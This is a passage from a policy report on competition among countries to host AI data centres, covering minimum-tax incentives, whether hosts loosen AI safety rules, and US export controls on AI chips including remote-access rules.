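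The host can do better by changing the form of its offer. Under the 2021 rules, an ordinary tax credit was no better than a tax holiday, because both reduced the tax the company had paid. The January package adds a safe harbour for incentives that depend on what a company spends or physically produces. A company may now count such a credit as tax paid, up to 5.5 per cent of its payroll or its depreciation, whichever is larger. The OECD text applies the 5.5 per cent to both, although some summaries can be read as capping the relief at the whole of depreciation, which would be far more generous.

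Suppose the host ends the tax holiday, charges 15 per cent, and then gives a credit on server purchases that cancels the whole $90 million. If depreciation is $1 billion a year, the company may count $55 million as tax paid:

- effective rate: $55 million ÷ $600 million = 9.17 per cent
- shortfall: 15 − 9.17 = 5.83 per cent
- top-up tax: 5.83 per cent × $350 million = $20.4 million.

A refundable credit, which the government pays out in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it, works even better. The 2021 rules already treated it as extra income. With a $90 million refundable credit, the company is treated as having paid $90 million of tax on $690 million of income, an effective rate of 13.04 per cent, and owes $8.6 million in top-up tax.

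| Host's offer, worth $90 million before top-up tax | Top-up tax with 5 per cent carve-out | Top-up tax with 2026 carve-out | What the company keeps with 5 per cent carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | $52.5 million | $34.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Non-refundable credit on spending | $20.4 million | $13.4 million | $69.6 million |
| Refundable credit | $8.6 million | $6.3 million | $81.4 million |

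The host gives up the same $90 million each time, before any top-up tax it collects itself, but the company keeps nearly twice as much when the host replaces the tax holiday with an ordinary credit. Rich governments could already get this result with refundable credits. Many developing countries can't afford those, and according to Bruegel's analysis, they may now face pressure to offer the non-refundable kind, which the minimum tax had given them a reason to refuse.

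The credit works especially well for data centres because chips wear out, or at least go out of date, quickly. In the example, the top-up tax disappears once depreciation passes about $1.64 billion a year. If a company paid $10 billion for servers with a five-year life, they would depreciate by $2 billion a year and have a book value of $5 billion halfway through. If the company still made $600 million, it would owe no top-up tax. A company whose assets wear out more slowly can instead choose a cap of 1 per cent of their book value, but that is only $50 million for $5 billion of assets.

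PwC's *Substance-based tax incentive safe harbour for Pillar Two Groups* (2026) predicts that the safe harbour will mainly benefit places with high payrolls and a lot of manufacturing, and that many developing economies will gain little. Data centres are probably an exception, because chips cost about the same everywhere, so a data centre produces about as much depreciation in a poor country as in a rich one.

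To qualify, an incentive must be open to taxpayers generally, and the company must already have spent the money. A megadeal that depends on officials' discretion does not qualify. This favours published formulas over private bargains, which should make offers easier to compare. But the American state exemptions that overran their forecasts so badly were also automatic and based on a formula. The OECD cap restricts only how much relief escapes top-up tax, so a host can still give up any amount of revenue.

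Dom (2026), in *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe’s tax incentives*, points out that nobody published an estimate of the new rule's effects before governments agreed to it. Dom tried to measure how much room the rule gives each EU country for tax incentives. Relative to the size of their economies, Luxembourg, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany ranked near the top on both payroll and assets. Ireland, which has many data centres, ranked higher on assets than on payroll. Dom had no consistent figures for depreciation, the measure that matters most for chips, and many EU countries already tax profits at more than 15 per cent, so the rankings indicate what governments could do with the rule and are not a forecast.

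### When the owner is American

If an American group owned the same data centre, with the same tax holiday, a host with a domestic top-up tax would still collect $52.5 million. If the host had no such tax, no other country could collect a top-up tax, and the only remaining charge would be the American tax on foreign profits.

That tax would be at most $84 million, or 14 per cent of $600 million. It could be zero, for example if the group made another $600 million in a country that charges 28 per cent, because it would then have paid $168 million on $1.2 billion of foreign profit, an average of 14 per cent.

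| Owner | Host has a domestic top-up tax | Host collects | Other governments collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| German group | Yes | $52.5 million | Nothing |
| German group | No | Nothing | Germany: $52.5 million |
| American group | Yes | $52.5 million | United States: between nothing and $31.5 million |
| American group | No | Nothing | United States: between nothing and $84 million |

The host's incentives are therefore different when it wants an American company. A domestic top-up tax costs the German group nothing, because Germany would have taken the money anyway. It costs an American group with enough highly taxed profit elsewhere the full $52.5 million a year, so a host competing for hyperscalers has a reason not to adopt one. If an American group would owe the full 14 per cent at home, the top-up tax costs it little or nothing, because the United States has to credit the host's tax like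 any other foreign income tax. How many hyperscalers are in each position depends on their mix of foreign profits, which varies from year to year.

A German cloud company that built in the same country as the American one would also be at a disadvantage. If the host country offered a tax holiday and had no domestic top-up tax, the German company would owe Germany $52.5 million, while its rival might owe nothing. Host countries could remove the difference by adopting the top-up tax, but they would have to value the revenue more than the data centre.

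A host might also charge the top-up tax and return the money as a grant. The OECD is writing guidance on such refunds, and on incentives that technically qualify for the new safe harbour but serve mainly to cancel the minimum tax. Until governments finish that work, it will be hard to say how far a determined host can undercut the minimum tax.

### Offers that the minimum tax does not touch

Sales tax and property tax are not taxes on profit, so waiving them does not lower the effective rate used for the minimum tax. In the earlier worked example, the exemption on servers saved the operator $84 million a year. If that saving raised profit by the same amount, the top-up tax on it would be at most $12.6 million, so the company would keep at least 85 per cent of the benefit, compared with 42 per cent under the tax holiday above.

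Cheap land, discounted power and faster permits also escape the minimum tax, because they lower a company's costs without lowering its tax rate. A cash grant normally counts as income, as a refundable credit does. An immediate tax write-off for equipment escapes too, because it only moves tax from one year to another and the rules adjust for that.

Most subsidy offers in the United States, which hosts the most AI compute, are therefore outside the agreement. Georgia's exemption and Louisiana's deal with Meta would look much the same if the country had adopted all of the 2021 agreement. This limit on the minimum tax predates the side-by-side arrangement and probably matters more for data centres.

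Where the minimum tax does apply, the carve-out favours data centres. Dom explains that it was meant to focus the tax on profits that companies shift through patents, brands and other intangible assets, and to spare a routine return on real activity. A company that holds patents and earns $600 million with $50 million of tangible assets would owe $89.6 million. The data centre owes $52.5 million on the same profit because it owns much more equipment. A data centre that earns less than 7.4 per cent of the value of its assets in 2026 owes no top-up tax, even with a complete tax holiday.

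Investors get far less relief for the jobs they create. A factory with 5,000 workers paid $50,000 each has a payroll of $250 million, which at 5 per cent shelters $12.5 million of profit. The data centre's assets shelter $250 million, 20 times as much.

### India, the UAE and Malaysia

India's tax holiday is also hard for the minimum tax to reach, but for a different reason. The Indian company that owns the building and chips still pays tax above the minimum rate, so there is nothing in India to top up. The exempt profit belongs to the foreign company. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, the exemption removes that company's tax link to India, so the profit will probably count as earned in the country where the company is based.

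The value of India's tax holiday then depends on where the seller is located. A hyperscaler that sells Indian computing through an Irish company would face Ireland's 15 per cent minimum. If it sells through a company in a country without a domestic top-up tax, it may pay only the American tax on foreign profits, or nothing if its average foreign tax rate is high enough. The American exemption therefore matters for India because it affects how profits booked in a third country are taxed.

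India has accepted the January 2026 package but seems not to have a top-up tax yet. PwC's *Corporate* (2026), a summary of Indian tax law reviewed in May, covers the new data centre exemption and a cut in the Minimum Alternate Tax, an older tax on some companies, but does not mention a global minimum tax. BDO's *India key tax developments and cross border implications* describes India as moving towards one. The lack of a top-up tax costs India little on data centres that use the exemption as intended.

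The UAE does have a domestic top-up tax, and in June 2026 its government updated the OECD guidance that applies to the tax for financial years from 2025 onwards. If the American-owned data centre in the example were there, the UAE would collect the $52.5 million and the side-by-side arrangement would make no difference. This limits what the UAE can offer through its profits tax, but it can still offer energy, capital and speed, which the minimum tax does not affect.

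Malaysia introduced a domestic top-up tax through a 2023 finance act, for financial years starting in 2025 or later, so a plain tax holiday there has lost much of its value to a large multinational. But Malaysia has long given investors allowances based on capital spending, which resemble the incentives that the new safe harbour protects. Whether a particular allowance qualifies would depend on how much discretion officials have in granting it.

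So in two of these hosts the exemption for American groups does not change the tax due locally, and in the third the untaxed profit arises elsewhere. The gap is widest in countries that have neither a domestic top-up tax nor an ordinary tax near 15 per cent. Most low-tax jurisdictions have adopted the top-up tax, so there are fewer such countries than the political fight over the exemption might suggest.

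### What the tax has raised and changed

Ireland offers the best evidence that hosts can collect substantial revenue from the minimum tax. Its deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, expects the higher rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The 2027 figure is nearly €1,000 per resident. Many of Ireland's largest taxpayers are American, and Ireland can still charge them the higher rate because it collects as the host.

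Countries that planned to collect tax on low-taxed profits in other countries have lost more. In an early estimate, the British government expected the whole package to raise £2 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal*. American groups often hold foreign subsidiaries through British companies. The United Kingdom could have topped up the tax on those subsidiaries under the original rules, but it no longer can.

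Sumability's *Loopholes in Global Tax Deal Will Sharply Limit Revenue, EU Watchdog Warns*, a brief digest of an EU report, puts worldwide revenue from the minimum tax at about $136 billion a year, after losses to the exemption for tangible assets and to tax credits. Governments had hoped for between $100 billion and $240 billion. The $136 billion estimate predates the American exemption and the new safe harbour, both of which should reduce revenue.

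Critics in Europe think even this revenue is not worth the trouble. The German research institute ZEW argued in 2025 that the EU should suspend the tax because it was the only large economy applying it, which put European firms at a disadvantage. Japan and the United Kingdom also apply the tax, but European firms are still at a disadvantage against American ones. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Koch, Rehrl and Spengel assessed all the anti-avoidance rules the EU has adopted since 2015. They found that the rules had closed some routes for shifting profit, but that the extra revenue looked small beside the added complexity and the distortions to investment. They judged the rules as a package, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the minimum tax.

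The effect on tax rates is easiest to see in places such as Bermuda, where large multinationals used to pay nothing. Evidence of the effect on investment will take longer. The first returns, for 2024, reached many tax offices only in mid-2026, and France, Belgium and Turkey extended their deadlines. *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a review by Orbitax, a tax software company, of filings in 34 jurisdictions, but the review covers how tax departments managed the work. No one yet has the data to tell whether any data centre moved because of the tax.

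### A floor with a gap under the largest hosting companies

The Bruegel analysis argues that the minimum tax could have unravelled after the American withdrawal without the January deal, which kept the common forms, exchange of information and peer reviews in place. Pascal Saint-Amans, who wrote the analysis, ran the OECD's tax work when governments struck the 2021 deal, so he has a stake in its survival. But events since January support him, as governments have continued to adopt domestic top-up taxes, including some that had charged large companies little or nothing.

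On a less favourable reading, the deal leaves a gap in the minimum tax for the five American companies that own most AI compute. A host country without a domestic top-up tax can now offer each of them a tax holiday that only the American government can claw back. Saint-Amans himself accepts that the deal gives American companies a competitive advantage and may help the United States attract investment.

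For tax on profits, the rescue reading is more accurate, because the gap closes wherever the host decides to collect. But the minimum tax never did much to limit the data centre race as a whole. It applies to one kind of offer, exempts much of the profit from owning expensive equipment, and now leaves more room for credits on spending. In Janeba and Schjelderup's model, governments respond to a minimum tax by competing with subsidies instead, and the January package makes that switch easier for governments that are short of cash.

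The global minimum tax did not need every government to join, because a government that stayed out lost revenue to those that enforced the tax. This incentive was enough to bring in Bermuda and the Bahamas, which had built their economies partly on low taxes. It failed with the United States, which could threaten European companies with losses much larger than the top-up tax at stake. A similar mechanism should work best where the reluctant hosts are small and the companies' home government is willing, or at least does not retaliate.

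An agreed rule also works better if it is tied to the company or its customers, because a host country has little control over either. Governments are negotiating a UN tax convention that could move in that direction. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, describes it as an attempt to give developing countries more say, with a separate protocol on taxing services sold across borders, including digital ones. If countries taxed cloud services where the customers are, a company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre, and a host could not waive it. Such a tax would fall mainly on American companies, and according to the Bruegel analysis, Washington is unlikely ever to agree to a multilateral tax on digital services.

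## Are hosts competing by loosening AI safety rules?

There is no public record of a government waiving an AI safety rule to win a particular data centre. The nearest case is the United States, which dropped two sets of safety conditions on data centres in 2025. The main AI safety laws apply to companies that develop AI models or sell them in a particular market, wherever the chips are, so hosting the chips gives a government no power to waive them. Hosts do control safety rules for the data centre itself, but few governments have written any.

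### What the main laws apply to

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A company that trains such a model in a country with no security rules must still secure the data centre if it wants European customers. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre on another continent.

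Most of these duties begin when a model goes on the market, so a developer that uses a new model only for its own research can probably postpone them. American state laws are stricter on this point.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers needed to run a model) and how they manage risks from models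 they use only internally. New York also requires a summary of those internal risks every three months, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| Law | What brings a company under it | Start date |
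|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Putting a model on the EU market | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Selling or using the system in the EU | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Training a model above the computing threshold | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating such a model in New York | January 2027 |
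| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Being a large developer of such models | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

A company that trains its models in Texas is still subject to New York's law if New Yorkers can use them. It could avoid the law only by giving up those customers. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. This is the California effect, which was seen earlier in car regulation.

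### Rules on the building

A host could require data centres to have guards and strong cyber defences, check who rents their chips, report very large clusters of chips, and admit inspectors. Another host could attract developers by not imposing these rules, unless the developers' home governments applied the same rules to their sites abroad or chip suppliers made them a condition of sale.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Earlier that month, Biden had issued a second order offering federal land for AI data centres on terms that covered security and government testing of the models. Trump revoked it in July 2025, in an order that offered developers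 faster permits and federal sites.

Both decisions loosened safety rules that applied to data centres, and the second was part of an offer to developers. But the administration was removing AI regulation generally, which it justified as a way to stay ahead of China, and there is little sign that it feared losing data centres over these rules. The United States already had most of the world's AI compute, and filling in a report costs a company very little.

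That low cost is a reason to doubt that many hosts will offer such waivers. Suppose a host requires a 100-megawatt site to employ 20 extra security staff at $150,000 each, or $3 million a year. With the discount rate and closing value in the Carnegie financial model, the staff would cost about $37 million over the life of the site, which is worth around $10 billion. In the same model, opening three months late costs $178 million. Waiving the rule would therefore be worth about as much to the company as opening three weeks earlier.

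If a host required inspectors to approve each site before the chips ran, and approval took three months, the delay would cost the company nearly five times as much as the guards. Governments that compete on speed are therefore more likely to give up inspections before opening than permanent security rules. They could avoid choosing between speed and inspections by inspecting sites during construction.

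Fast approval can also help a host impose conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend it for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments, and argue that a government able to shorten its approvals has room to negotiate terms. In their model, opening six months earlier is worth $353 million, more than nine times the cost of the security staff. Their example conditions do not include safety, but a host could add a safety condition at little risk to the investment.

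The lack of known waivers is only weak evidence that hosts are not offering them. Most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary (International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so in most countries there is no rule to waive. Many data centre deals are also secret, and a host that simply doesn't enforce a rule leaves no document.

### What hosts have loosened instead

Hosts have openly offered quicker planning and environmental approval, as Texas did for OpenAI's Abilene site. Local voters bear much of the harm from hasty planning. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties in the November 2026 elections campaigned on rising power bills that voters linked to data centres. Such opposition limits how far hosts can compete on approval speed, but it would do less to protect AI safety rules, which mostly benefit people elsewhere.

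India's government first planned a data protection law with strict rules on keeping data in the country, which worried foreign hyperscalers. *The Tax Holiday Fuelling India's Data Centre Super Cycle* (Aguinaga, 2026), an article published by a real estate industry group, reports that the final version was much weaker and that industry leaders think the tax holiday partly makes up for this change. In their view, the weaker law made India easier for foreign companies to use, but companies that no longer had to store Indian data in India had less need of Indian data centres, so the government set out to attract foreign work instead. The evidence is a few executives' opinions, and the government may have had other reasons.

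India is also exploring "data embassies" in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat, where foreign governments could keep data that would not be subject to Indian law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law with similar arrangements in April 2025, and Estonia has kept backups of state records in Luxembourg on comparable terms for several years. The head of Equinix India, a data centre operator, supports the idea because it would help India meet other countries' privacy rules.

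Data in a data embassy fall under the guest country's law instead of the host's. The risk for AI safety is that an agreement could keep the host's officials out of the building, so they couldn't check whether the guest was storing records or training an AI model. Supporters mostly have government records in mind, and Aguinaga notes that India would first need to change its regulations substantially.

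Japan in 2018 and Singapore in 2021 also relaxed their copyright laws to let companies copy many works for computer analysis, which covers much of what AI training requires. Both changes came before the current rush to build AI data centres, so they are poor evidence that countries are loosening rules to attract them. In Australia, technology companies argued that a similar exception would attract investment in AI, but the government ruled one out in October 2025.

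The EU has tried to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training in places with looser copyright rules. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its preamble says that this applies to models offered in the EU wherever they were trained. The aim is a rule that a host country cannot waive. However, the preamble is not binding by itself, and courts may not accept that EU copyright law reaches copying done in Singapore.

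### Laws that governments have weakened for other reasons

The EU has loosened the AI Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 to reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026, by at least 16 months. It also banned some further uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

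The EU wants more AI data centres, but delaying its high-risk rules can't have directly attracted any. The rules cover AI systems that companies sell or use in Europe, so a company benefits equally from the delay whether its chips are in Finland or Texas. If competition played a part, the EU was competing to have European companies develop and adopt AI.

New York also weakened its law before passing it. Fines in earlier versions of the RAISE Act started at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiators cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers also brought the text closer to California's. The smaller fines give companies no reason to build data centres in New York, because the law covers any frontier model that New Yorkers can use.

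### Threats to leave

AI companies have sometimes warned that they would leave a place because of its AI laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The EU later adopted the law, with duties on general-purpose models, and OpenAI still sells its products in Europe. A company can avoid a law on selling models only by giving up the sales, which in the EU would mean leaving a very large market.

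In 2024, a California bill known as SB 1047 proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who sponsored it, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

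A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency, so the warnings may have helped to produce a lighter law. The vetoed bill would also have made operators of large clusters check the identity of customers who rented enough computing to train a very large model. Wiener's reply was weaker on this point, because an operator could have avoided the checks by putting the cluster in Nevada. SB 53 does not require these checks, but the public argument was mostly about start-ups and engineers, and there is no sign that California dropped them to keep data centres.

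Companies can also fight state laws in court. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one, as Addicting Info reports. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but industry had criticised the law from the start and Colorado had already delayed it. The law concerned discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, so the case offers little evidence about rules against catastrophic accidents.

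### Federal pressure on the states

The White House has put more open pressure on state AI laws than any data centre developer has. In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an order that pursued the same aim through lawsuits and funding.

The order told federal agencies to consider limiting grants to states that had no AI laws of the kind it opposed, or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce them, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. It singled out the money states would have left over from BEAD, a federal programme for rural internet connections, after building their networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported in June that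 about $20 billion was at stake.

The Justice Department set up its team for challenging state laws in January 2026, but the Commerce Department missed its March deadlines for listing "onerous" state laws and for tying the broadband money to them, according to *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026). It still had not published either document in June (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). At the end of September, senators from both parties were asking for guidance on how states could use the money, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). California accepted its broadband funding in November while disputing the conditions, but *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) describes a dispute about internet and telephone rules, not AI.

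States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois passed its safety law with votes from nearly all its legislators in both parties. So the threat to withhold money doesn't seem to have deterred many states. Private persuasion may have worked better. Axios reports that the White House contacted legislators in Republican states to change bills it disliked, though nobody can count the bills that legislators dropped after being contacted.

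This pressure differs from a race between hosts, in which each state loosens its rules to gain at the others' expense. The White House wants a single light standard for all states, which would leave none with an advantage. Its March 2026 legislative proposal would also let states keep their zoning laws on where AI infrastructure may go, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Congress would thus override many of the state laws on AI companies, which a host can't undercut, and leave in place the local rules that hosts can trade away for investment.

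A House draft from June 2026 would instead bar states from regulating AI model development for three years and, in exchange, put federal duties on large developers to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A federal floor like this could be stronger than the state laws if Congress enforced it well, and no state could undercut it. By late October Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. WilmerHale expects much more state and federal legislation after the Democrats' large gains in November.

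### Can a host tighten its rules after the data centre opens?

A host that offers loose rules to win a data centre might tighten them later. The economist Raymond Vernon called this kind of reversal the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before an oil company drills, it can choose between countries, so each has to offer good terms. Once it has built wells and pipelines, it can't move them, and the government can demand more. Many governments did so in the 1970s, often by taking over the oil fields.

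Data centres only partly fit this pattern, because chips make up most of the cost and can be moved elsewhere. In the earlier example, a $10 billion site has $7 billion of servers that last five years. Suppose the other $3 billion, for the building and power equipment, loses its value evenly over 20 years.

| Time | Building and power equipment | Servers | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | $3 billion | $7 billion | Replace servers in 5 years |
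| Year 5 | $2.25 billion | Nothing | Spend another $7 billion here or elsewhere |
| Year 10 | $1.5 billion | Nothing | The same |
| Year 15 | $0.75 billion | Nothing | The same |

The host's bargaining position is weak before construction and stays fairly weak until late in the project, because the chips usually arrive last. It is strongest in the first year or two of operation, when moving the servers would interrupt a very profitable business. It weakens each time the company has to buy new servers.

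Even then, if it left, the company would lose a building with a working power connection. Such buildings are scarce, and replacing one could take two years or more. After 15 years, the building in the example is still worth about 20 times the lifetime cost of the extra security staff, so a modest safety rule would not drive an established data centre away. Washington state has already used this kind of leverage by charging data centres sales tax on replacement servers.

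The company's better threat is to build its next data centre elsewhere. World compute is growing so fast that a hyperscaler's existing sites will soon be a small part of what it owns, so a government that tightens its rules on them risks losing a share of much larger future investment. Vernon's oil companies had fewer alternatives because they had to go where the oil was. A host with plentiful power has some of the same advantage that oil-rich countries had, which is another reason why speed and electricity strengthen its bargaining position more than generous subsidies do.

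Long guarantees also limit what the host can change, but mostly on tax. Amazon has a 50-year sales tax exemption in Indiana, and India's exemption runs to 2047. Neither promise prevents a new safety law. Oil and mining contracts sometimes go further and include clauses that protect the investor from changes in the law generally. Data centre contracts could contain similar clauses, and many are secret, so outsiders wouldn't know.

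Changing terms late can be expensive for a host government. In 2012 India passed a tax law that applied to past deals. Cairn Energy, a British oil company, challenged its tax bill under an investment treaty and won about $1.2 billion in 2020, and India repealed the law the next year. A new safety rule that applied to every data centre from a future date would be much easier to defend, but a government could still expect companies to threaten claims.

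Money can also make a host reluctant to use the power it has. Loudoun County in Virginia expects data centres to pay it about $3,000 in tax this year for each resident. A county that depends this much on one industry will be slow to upset it. But Loudoun doesn't write AI safety law, which in the United States falls to states and perhaps Congress. Virginia's state government loses money on its data centre tax exemption, while its counties gain. Illinois bars local governments from regulating AI at all, so its towns can't add safety rules or bargain them away.

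In a small country such as Trinidad and Tobago, the national government that signed agreements with American technology companies would also write any safety rules for their data centres. The government could get a significant share of its revenue from one large site, and it would have few inspectors of its own with the skills to check what the chips were being used for.

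## Does the race to host weaken controls on AI chip exports?

The United States can refuse to let AI chips go to a host, so it doesn't have to rely on the host's inspectors to keep them out. American companies design nearly all the best AI chips, so a host that wants a leading data centre usually needs Washington's permission, or at least its tolerance. Competition for investment may lead a host to look less closely at who buys or rents the chips, but it may also lead a host that needs Washington's approval to offer stricter checks than its rivals do. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which of these happened seems to have depended largely on whether the host needed a licence.

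### How American rules reach a foreign data centre

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who needs an export licence, looking first at the destination. It sorts countries into lettered groups. The strictest, D:5, contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, and the UAE was until July 2026, so sellers needed a licence to ship AI chips to both at a time when they could ship them to Malaysia without one.

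BIS also looks at who controls the buyer. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. The rule also covers companies headquartered in Macau or the other D:5 countries, and subsidiaries of companies based in any of these places (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, but the American rules also apply to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

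Neither test stopped Chinese companies from renting chips. Suppose a Singaporean company bought 10,000 chips, installed them in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and rented them to a Chinese AI developer. The buyer was not Chinese, Malaysia was not on the list, and no chip entered China, yet the developer could train a model almost as if it had the chips at home. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Chinese companies turned to data centres in South-east Asia for this reason after losing direct access to advanced chips in 2022. BIS has since made claims about the legal status of such past arrangements. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

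A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now covers renting. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

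12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That many H100s need roughly one megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt site that rented out 1 per cent of its capacity to Chinese customers could need a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies to a data centre that starts serving such customers after buying its chips. Those that already served them have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

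### From national caps to a list of risky hosts

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI diffusion rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and put new controls on the weights of unpublished AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China and other embargoed countries could buy almost none. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India, were in a middle tier with national caps on chip purchases.

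The standard cap for a country was 790 million units of total processing performance over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene was running 100,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB200 chips by December 2025. At about 40,000 units per chip, that is about five times the cap.

The caps would have limited how much any middle-tier host could win through tax breaks. But the diffusion rule also gave hosts a reason to compete by being strict on security. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States, and companies could get more chips by qualifying as trusted users. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures. BIS had already opened the trusted-user scheme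 in October 2024 to data centres that met high standards of physical and cyber security, as *Export license exception expanded* reports.

The diffusion rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had objected to it, and the Trump administration promised a replacement without settling its details. For the next 18 months BIS went back to the older tests, which were based on destination and headquarters. The rule of November 2026 formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

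That November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with users who are not allowed to have them. Sellers need no licence to supply American-owned companies in these countries if they file reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting senior officials.

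| Period | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, as written in January 2025 | National cap | National cap | National cap |
| In practice until July 2026 | Licence | Licence | No licence unless the buyer's parent was in a D:5 country or Macau |
| July to November 2026 | No licence for the government and ten named companies | Licence | As before |
| Since 19 November 2026 | As before, plus limits on renting | Licence, plus limits on renting | Licence unless the buyer is American-owned, plus limits on renting |

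### When does it pay a host to look away?

Most of the harm from diverted chips falls on the United States, or at least on what the US government considers its security, while the host gets the investment. This resembles the earlier example of a safety rule worth more to the rest of the world than to the host, except that here the supplier can punish the host.

Suppose American chips and investment are worth A to a host, strict checks would cost it tenants and investors worth C, and loose checks carry a probability p of losing A. Loose checks pay if

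C > p × A.

Malaysia's investment figures give a rough idea of what it could gain or lose from loose checks. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion (US$15 billion), while China invested about RM38 billion, according to Mustaffa. If all the Chinese investment depended on it, loose checking would increase Malaysia's expected investment only if the chance of losing the American investment was below 63 per cent (38 ÷ 60). Most of the Chinese investment surely does not depend on loose checks, and if a quarter did, the threshold would fall to 16 per cent.

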